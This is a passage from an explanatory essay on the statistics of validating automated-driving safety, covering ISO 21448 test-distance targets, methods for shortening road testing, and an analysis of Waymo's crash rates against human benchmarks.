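The hazard is that the brake may fire when nothing is in the way, causing the driver behind to hit the car or passengers to fall. The standard lets engineers exclude a hazardous behaviour from further analysis if drivers can generally control its effects or if it causes no harm. Neither is true of a rear-end collision, so the engineers must set an acceptance criterion.

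The test first needs a benchmark, and this example uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The brake must not fire for no reason more often than that, because it should not cause more collisions than it could prevent. This benchmark is strict because most false brakings do not end in a collision, but it is also lenient because no emergency brake prevents every rear-end collision.

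The benchmark is the average distance that people drive between rear-end collisions:

distance between collisions = total distance driven per year / rear-end collisions per year

Suppose, with made-up figures, that drivers in a large country cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 1.5 million rear-end collisions. That is one collision per 2 million miles, so the brake may fire falsely at most once per 2 million miles. The standard suggests using the highest plausible mileage and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. Engineers can also multiply the distance by a safety factor and correct for collisions that happened after a driver had braked for good reason.

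The last step converts the criterion into what the standard calls a validation target, the evidence that would show that the brake meets the criterion. For road testing this is a distance to drive without a single false braking:

test distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / acceptance criterion

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is 3.0, which is the rule of three again. The brake has to cover about 6 million miles. If the engineers allow one false braking during the test, they have to drive further:

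| Confidence | Distance with no false braking | Distance with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.2 million miles | 4.6 million miles |
| 95% | 6.0 million miles | 9.5 million miles |
| 99% | 9.2 million miles | 13.3 million miles |

ISO 21448 does not require a particular confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%. At that level, a brake that narrowly fails the criterion has a one-in-three chance of passing the test. They calculate that 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as much driving, but the formula gives about 4.2. Their figure would be correct if the starting level were 63%.

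### What passing the test means

Requiring a long test without failures protects the public from bad brakes, but it also rejects many good ones. A brake that fires falsely once per 4 million miles is twice as good as the criterion demands, but has only a 22% chance of completing 6 million miles without a false braking. A brake ten times better than the criterion passes 74% of the time. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a brake much better than the criterion requires.

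If the brake fires falsely at 5 million miles, the engineers can't just extend the test in the hope of a better average. Suppose they decide, after that false braking, to continue to 9.5 million miles and accept the brake if it has no more. Either rule alone would pass a borderline brake 5% of the time, but using the second as a fallback for the first raises this to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that a failed test has to start again, after a change to the brake if the failure was severe enough. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, do let engineers check the results as they come in. They help when a few failures occur, but they hardly shorten the minimum test. To finish sooner than the ordinary test at 99% confidence, a sequential test would have to reject more than 92% of the brakes that meet its own stricter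 target.

The 6 million miles must also resemble the driving that customers will do. If heavy rain makes up 2% of the distance, the test includes 120,000 miles of it. Having no false brakings in those miles supports a limit of one per 40,000 miles, which is fifty times weaker than the overall limit. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) lists earlier work on setting targets under ISO 21448 and finds that none of it examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. Adding difficult weather to the route does not solve the problem by itself, because the overall rate then reflects a mix of conditions that no customer drives in, like the lopsided samples of cats and dogs in Wiesbrock's example.

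### Which rate is acceptable

The standard leaves the choice of criterion to the maker. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that it permits criteria without numbers but strongly encourages numerical ones. The standard lists several rules for justifying them, and these rules can lead to quite different test distances.

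The emergency-brake example seems to follow the rule of positive risk balance, under which a system must prevent more harm than it causes. If the brake prevents only half of all rear-end collisions, a fair comparison would allow it one false braking per 4 million miles, and the test would grow to 12 million miles. The rule also has an ethical weakness, because the people the brake injures, such as someone hit from behind when it reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, are not the people it saves.

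A second rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. If last year's brake fired falsely once per 5 million miles, this year's must do so no more often, and testing that takes 15 million miles. The rule needs a comparable system with a known failure rate, so it doesn't work for the first product of its kind.

Under the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the maker should keep reducing risk as long as each further reduction is worth its cost. If a cheap software check could halve the number of false brakings, the maker should add it, even if the brake already meets a numerical limit. ALARP is the only one of these rules that requires further improvement after a system has met its target. It is also the hardest to convert into a required driving distance, because "reasonably"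 depends on a judgement about cost.

A fourth rule limits the added risk of death from a new technology to a small fraction of the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. Some engineers have proposed a stricter aim, "effectively no fleet incidents", because a large fleet can have many incidents even if each car rarely fails. At one false braking per 2 million miles, a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would brake falsely 5,000 times a year.

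The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not define an acceptable level of risk or give a method for choosing one. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which appears stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. They must also add safeguards against the risks they cannot eliminate, inform users, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. These duties do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle-approval law, but future rules under that law must take them into account.

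### Why the method breaks down for very low rates

One false braking per 2 million miles takes much less driving to demonstrate than a target for deaths. In 2013 the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation, published by the research organisation RAND, as its point of comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 275 million miles by mid-2026, years after they began carrying passengers. A thousand test cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would need almost three years, with no major software update in that time.

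Betschinske and colleagues note that regulators' and engineers' expectations about testing do not match the formula. A draft technical specification for automated driving suggests that cars that let the driver look away need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to keep watching. Applying the emergency-brake calculation to these cars would require an impractical test distance.

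Aircraft have even stricter targets. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested together would still take 114 years. Even with a target of one failure per billion hours, a single unit would take about 114,000 years on average. Waiting for one failure is also a poor test because the result depends heavily on luck.

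Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, but the last one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond what the programmers observed.

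Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that make few decisions. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing the program to the aircraft target takes about 16 months. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so the same computer can test it no faster than real time. An emergency brake re-examines the road many times a second, which makes it closer to the flight controller.

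Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, at City University in London, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered the available kinds of evidence, including testing, reliability growth, backup designs and good engineering practice, and found that each could support claims only up to a point. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these were often still several orders of magnitude short of what some real systems required. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society could refuse to deploy such systems, accept them with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target, and that the last option was a political decision about acceptable risk.

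Their critics drew opposite lessons from this. Some engineers think that assigning probabilities to design errors is self-deception and want better development practices without numbers. Others cited the impossibility of proof to defend civil aviation's existing approach, which certifies software by how it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) answered both groups. It argued that probabilities are hard to avoid, because deciding which development practices work best requires some estimate of how often the resulting systems fail. It also argued that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful, because the people responsible can see from it what they are accepting. This reply is convincing, but the missing evidence is still just as hard to collect.

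Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system, the budget and the available methods. By 2011 cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted from the length of the test to the test set-up, including whether it could recognise a wrong answer. Some targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundredth of the rate allowed for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier.

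### Dividing the claim and reusing recorded data

Many ways to reduce testing rely on measuring events more frequent than the one of interest. The emergency-brake example assumes that every false braking causes a collision. Suppose instead that a car is close behind in one false braking out of five, and its driver then fails to stop one time in five. Only one false braking in 25 then leads to a collision, so the limit on false brakings relaxes to one per 80,000 miles and the test shrinks from 6 million miles to 240,000. The standard's version of this calculation also includes a factor for the severity of harm, which is 1 here because any collision counts.

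The reduction in required driving depends entirely on the two fractions. If the brake mistakes overpass shadows for obstacles on busy motorways, a car will be close behind much more often than one time in five. The fractions apply only to this brake on these roads, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that neglecting such dependencies can invalidate the result.

Engineers can also look inside the system. Before an emergency brake fires, its software has to predict a collision, and it makes many false predictions that never lead to braking. So:

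false brakings per mile = false predictions per mile × chance that a false prediction triggers the brake

Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence overall and divide the allowed 5% error equally between the two factors. To show that at most 1 false prediction in 250 triggers the brake, they need about 920 false predictions with no braking. They must also show that false predictions occur less than once per 8,000 miles. If the true rate is about one per 20,000 miles, a test of 147,000 miles would probably be enough. But collecting the 920 false predictions on the road would take more than 18 million miles, three times the original test, so the method saves driving only if those predictions can be collected another way.

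Recordings from earlier test drives are the obvious source of data. Car companies routinely store sensor data and replay it through new software, which makes its predictions as if it were on the road. Replay suits this hazard quite well, since the engineers only need to know whether the brake would have fired. But the recordings come from older cars, and a new camera, a different mounting position or even different vibration changes what the software receives. Nobody has an established method for showing that old recordings are equivalent to new ones. Traffic also changes over the years. In 2021 ZF, another parts supplier, announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have detected, but it has not published the details outsiders would need to judge the system.

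### Relying on two independent sensors

A brake could be designed to fire only when a camera and a radar both report an obstacle. If each mile counts as one trial and the two sensors make false reports independently, each sensor can make a false report about once per 1,400 miles, because both would then do so in the same mile only about once per 2 million miles (1,400 × 1,400). Testing each sensor for about 4,200 miles, less than a thousandth of the original distance, would support the claim.

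The test is shorter because the engineers replaced most of the evidence with an assumption that the two sensors' errors are independent. The experiments on separately written programs showed why this is risky. If 1% of one sensor's false reports have a cause that also produces a false report from the other, such as a metal plate in the road, both will report the same nonexistent obstacle about once per 132,000 miles. That is fifteen times the allowed rate, and 4,200 miles of testing would be very unlikely to reveal it.

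Statistical models can account for such shared causes, but only with data on joint failures, which are rare. Betschinske and colleagues add that a complete second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable. A brake that needs two sensors to agree will brake unnecessarily less often, but it will miss a pedestrian whenever either sensor does.

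### Simulation that seeks out rare failures

A simulator can create dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. The difficulty is to recover the true failure rate afterwards, and the standard solution, importance sampling, gives each simulated failure a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs on real roads / how often it occurs in the simulator

If one kind of sudden lane change happens once per 10,000 real miles but once per 10 simulated miles, a crash that follows it counts as one thousandth of a crash. The engineers see many crashes and still get an unbiased estimate of the real crash rate, if they know the real frequencies. Shuo Feng and colleagues used this approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), training simulated drivers to act dangerously at critical moments. They reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000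 times faster.

Liu, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Autoware, an open-source driving program, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a town with intersections and roundabouts and modelled its traffic on recordings of real drivers. Autoware crashed about once per 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. In a separate test of basic skills, it failed at least six of 14 scenarios. The simulation also revealed a previously unknown fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed.

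A crash rate this high is easy to measure, but a very low one is harder to demonstrate because small errors in the simulated traffic matter more. If the simulated drivers never do something that confuses the software, weighting the results cannot correct for its absence. The result also applies only to the roads and normal weather that the researchers simulated.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable system, the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cuts in front of the truck, and the simulator adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car, while a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of runs. The researchers then trained two programs to choose errors that cause collisions, giving each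 1,000 training runs. In 300 further runs, the first program caused a collision 95% of the time, but its errors all followed much the same pattern. The second caused only nine collisions, but with more varied and more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

The 95% is not a failure rate, because the program was looking for failures and the researchers did not weight its results into a rate. The 2,000 random runs support only the claim that the truck crashes in at most about 1 in 670 such encounters. The searches show that collisions are possible and what kind of sensor error produces them, much as Bak and Tran's backward search did for aircraft. The researchers assumed an upper limit on the position errors instead of measuring a real sensor, so the truck should do at least as well with any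 sensor that stays within that limit. This is a reasonable way to set a requirement, but someone still has to check that the sensor meets it in fog and rain.

Other researchers use near misses instead of simulation. They record how close each car came to a collision and extrapolate from the closest cases to estimate how often collisions happen, as flood engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. In one series of studies, the estimates matched national crash statistics and required far less driving than the standard test. But the estimates varied considerably depending on how the researchers measured closeness.

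### Counting what engineers already believe

The driving-distance formula leaves out what the makers learned before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes it as a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates that prior with the test results. Classical 95% confidence means that a brake worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. A Bayesian 95% means there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given the prior and the record. Decision-makers usually want the Bayesian probability.

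The choice of prior can shorten a test without any new evidence. The formula in ISO 21448 corresponds to a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that puts more weight on rates near zero, cuts the emergency-brake test from 6 million miles to 3.8 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the industry agrees on how to include earlier knowledge.

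Zhao and colleagues developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only two beliefs rather than a whole distribution. These are their confidence (θ) that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal (ε), and the lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Zhao and colleagues proved that, among the priors consistent with these beliefs, the one giving the least confidence in a claim after any given test record puts all its weight on two failure rates. One meets the goal and has weight θ, and the other is too high for the claim to be true and has the remaining weight. An assessor who uses this prior cannot be more optimistic than the stated beliefs allow.

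When the test has no failures, the two rates are the goal itself and a rate just above the claimed limit p. A clean record is more likely at the lower rate, and the odds in favour of the claim grow with the miles driven (n):

odds that the claim is true = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, so p is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The goal is a rate a hundred times lower. If assessors are 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal, their odds start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident in the claim, they need odds of 19 to 1, so the exponential factor must be 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that the classical calculation requires. With only 10% confidence beforehand, the odds start at 1 to 9, the factor must be 171, and the test takes 476 million miles.

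The method's weak point is θ, the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving, so much of the argument depends on where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, if engineers can verify it by conventional methods because it contains no machine learning. This is plausible for a small monitor with a clear task, but less so for detecting a person under a car, which Cruise's sensors had failed to do.

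The method does limit overconfidence in other ways. No amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim stricter than the original goal, because the assessors expressed no belief about lower rates. A failure also greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a car that has had one fatal crash needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. This is because the worst case here is a car that is either nearly perfect or too dangerous, and a death is much more likely if the car is too dangerous.

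Zhao and colleagues also considered a software update after 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles all count. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessors have replaced their strong belief that the old version met the goal with a weaker belief about the new one. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have to justify near-certainty that the new version is no worse with each update.

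### Why some road testing remains

Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing. Their ratings, which they described as subjective, covered whether each method's effect is measurable, what could invalidate it, what is still missing and how much access it needs to the system's internals. Dividing the claim, sequential testing and redundancy arguments had no major gaps in their mathematics, but the literature offered little practical guidance for using them. Simulated scenarios had a more basic problem, because the researchers found no agreed figure for how much of real traffic a set of scenarios must cover and no generally valid way to convert scenarios into an equivalent number of miles.

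Their conclusion seems sound because most of the shortcuts depend on facts that can only come from road data. Importance sampling requires knowing how often each situation really occurs, and replay requires evidence that old recordings match the new car. Engineers can combine methods, for example by replaying old drives to measure how often false predictions trigger the brake, but the combined result depends on the assumptions of every method used. Shorter road tests are still possible, and the remaining miles may be most useful for checking those assumptions directly. ISO 21448 also requires makers to keep monitoring the system after release, when customers drive far more miles than any test fleet and the data can show whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

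## Waymo's crash rate over 271 million driverless miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this mileage on its safety website, along with a list of crashes and the human crash rates it uses as a benchmark, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

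The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, for any crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag inflates, whoever was at fault. Injuries to anyone count, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The most severe category, "serious injury or worse", covers crashes in which a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

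Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. Each pair of figures in the table gives Waymo's crashes per million miles, then the human benchmark.

| City | Million miles | Any injury | Airbag inflated | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
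| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. Its injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's advantage looks largest in San Francisco (90%) and smallest in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the benchmarks differ, so the comparison depends heavily on how Waymo calculated them.

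### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It then makes several adjustments so that the two sets of figures count the same things.

Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the police-reported rate by about 1.47 (100/68). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported and expects serious-injury crashes to be better reported. If some of these crashes also go unreported, those comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

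Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the human benchmark excludes freeway crashes and miles. The benchmark also counts only passenger vehicles.

The largest adjustment may be for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and 2 times in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving in the centre, a fair benchmark is 4.8, because human drivers would crash that often on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this calculation with a fine grid of map squares, weighting the human crash rate in each square by Waymo's mileage there.

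Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts how often one of its own vehicles is in a crash, so the right comparison is with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make a fleet that was exactly average look about 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

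Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or in which nothing touched it, because police records do not count such vehicles either. This can exclude harmful crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that drove onto a San Francisco freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash would not count.

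### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, or 55 fewer. Its more precise figure for the reduction is 94.82%, which gives the counts behind it:

expected crashes = 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58

observed crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

The city figures imply that two of these crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. With so few events, the margin of error matters more than the average. An exact Poisson interval consists of all the true averages that are reasonably compatible with a count of 3. At the lower end, 3 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

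lower end: average 0.62, where P(3 or more) = 2.5%

upper end: average 8.77, where P(3 or fewer) = 2.5%

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had an estimated 1.1 serious crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.2. The benchmark for human drivers is about 21. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's rate is 85% to 99% lower. The interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the benchmark. Even at the upper end, though, Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

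The count may also omit some serious crashes. When Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it lists the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of the serious-crash count. Even with five more serious crashes, Waymo's total would be 86% below the benchmark.

Waymo's figures through December 2025, covering 170.7 million miles, implied three serious crashes. It has apparently had none in the 100 million miles since. This could mean the cars have improved, but a fleet with an unchanged crash rate would go that far without a serious crash about one time in six. The recent count may also be incomplete, because the newest crashes are the most likely to still lack police reports.

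The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles it covered there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo also sorts injury crashes by type. The table leaves out types with too few crashes for Waymo to report separately.

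| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a vehicle alongside | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
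| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo has almost eliminated the crashes that a driver causes by losing control or misjudging a junction. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. Together with crashes that follow an earlier collision, they account for about 60% of Waymo's injury crashes. Software that controls only one of the cars has limited ability to prevent either type.

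Waymo's table counts crashes together whether the Waymo hit another car or was hit. Understanding AI read the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting someone when it might have been partly to blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

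Most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping. In two of the rear-end crashes, the car may have braked for no reason, the same hazard as in the emergency-brake example. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have changed the software after studying the Cruise crash, in which the car caused harm by moving after the collision. Waymo has not confirmed this.

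### An independent count

Until 2026, Waymo's own researchers had made most of these comparisons. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the results but reported that a supporter conceded they would be more credible from someone else. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used a different method to make the two kinds of crash report comparable.

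Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward to allow for unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers instead adjusted the robotaxi rate downward by removing crashes that a person would not have reported. They began with 1,692 federal reports on driverless and test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads, or happened while a person was driving, leaving 736. They read the company's description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case where no two agreed. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

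Waymo had driven 50 million such miles by then, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, off the freeways, had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Much of the human mileage was in Los Angeles, where Waymo drove little, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the reduction only to 67%.

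The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, so they checked their judgements against the police involvement recorded in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they marked as reportable and 16% of the others. This difference supports their judgements, but they may have counted too many of Waymo's crashes, which would overstate its crash rate. The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions, some of which Waymo had partly blacked out.

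Teoh and colleagues distinguished cars that hit another vehicle from cars that were hit. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference. The data does not support the criticism some might make that a cautious car is hit from behind more often than an ordinary one.

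Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. Its exact confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, too wide to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

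The choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS estimates 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's covers the streets its cars use most. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the risk its cars face, but it depends on more modelling.

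A stricter test compares Waymo's current injury rate, which includes every alleged injury, with the lower IIHS benchmark, which includes only injuries reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo still had 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes in each of the four cities. This check is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the reduction would still be large without the adjustments, though smaller than 82%.

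### Deaths

Deaths are much harder to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their first answer was the 275 million miles without a death that it takes to demonstrate the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They also asked what it would take if the cars did have fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths:

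deaths needed = (1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96

miles needed = 96 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 8.8 billion

If the cars' fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same comparison for injuries would take only 161 million miles. They concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of such cars before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

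They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, called the 400 years "just silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 14 years. He was right about the years, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles.

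Koopman made a similar calculation for Waymo in 2024 in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. The company was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he assumed 5 miles per ride, or 13 million miles a year. He rounded the distance needed up to 300 million miles, all without a death. Driving that far would take 23 years, or about 20 if the rides were slightly longer. He called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype".

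The fleet then grew about sixteenfold. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have reached 300 million miles by about the end of August, a little over two years after the forecast. Koopman's arithmetic was sound for the "current deployment rates" he specified, but he had also expected the question to stay open for many years even with reasonable growth.

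Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026, none of which investigators considered the Waymo's fault. In two of them, human drivers hit empty Waymos from behind. One of these was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light. In the third, in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026, a car struck a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Dallas crash is not in Waymo's comparison, which covers five other cities and ends in June.

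That leaves two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, or 0.7 per 100 million. The exact interval is 0.1 to 2.7, which includes rates far below that of human drivers and rates more than twice as high. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quoted the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who had divided 127 million miles by the same two crashes and got one per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. Six months later the same division gave one per 136 million, which looks better than average. Two crashes are too few for either figure to show whether Waymo's rate is better or worse than average.

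Raifman's comparison also mixes units. He counted crashes that involved a Waymo, but the American average counts deaths, and a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle. The IIHS data allows a closer comparison. In the cities it studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with that rate would average about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This evidence favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. By the same calculation, Waymo would meet that standard at about 286 million miles with no further fatal crash, or at about 350 million miles with a third one.

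This comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for the streets Waymo uses. The company does not claim a lower death rate. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that there was not yet enough mileage to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman more recently estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. The mileage needed depends mainly on how much safer the cars are. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below RAND's human rate, about 580 million miles would give it a good chance of demonstrating some improvement, compared with 11 billion if the rate were only 20% lower.

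### Objections and Waymo's answers

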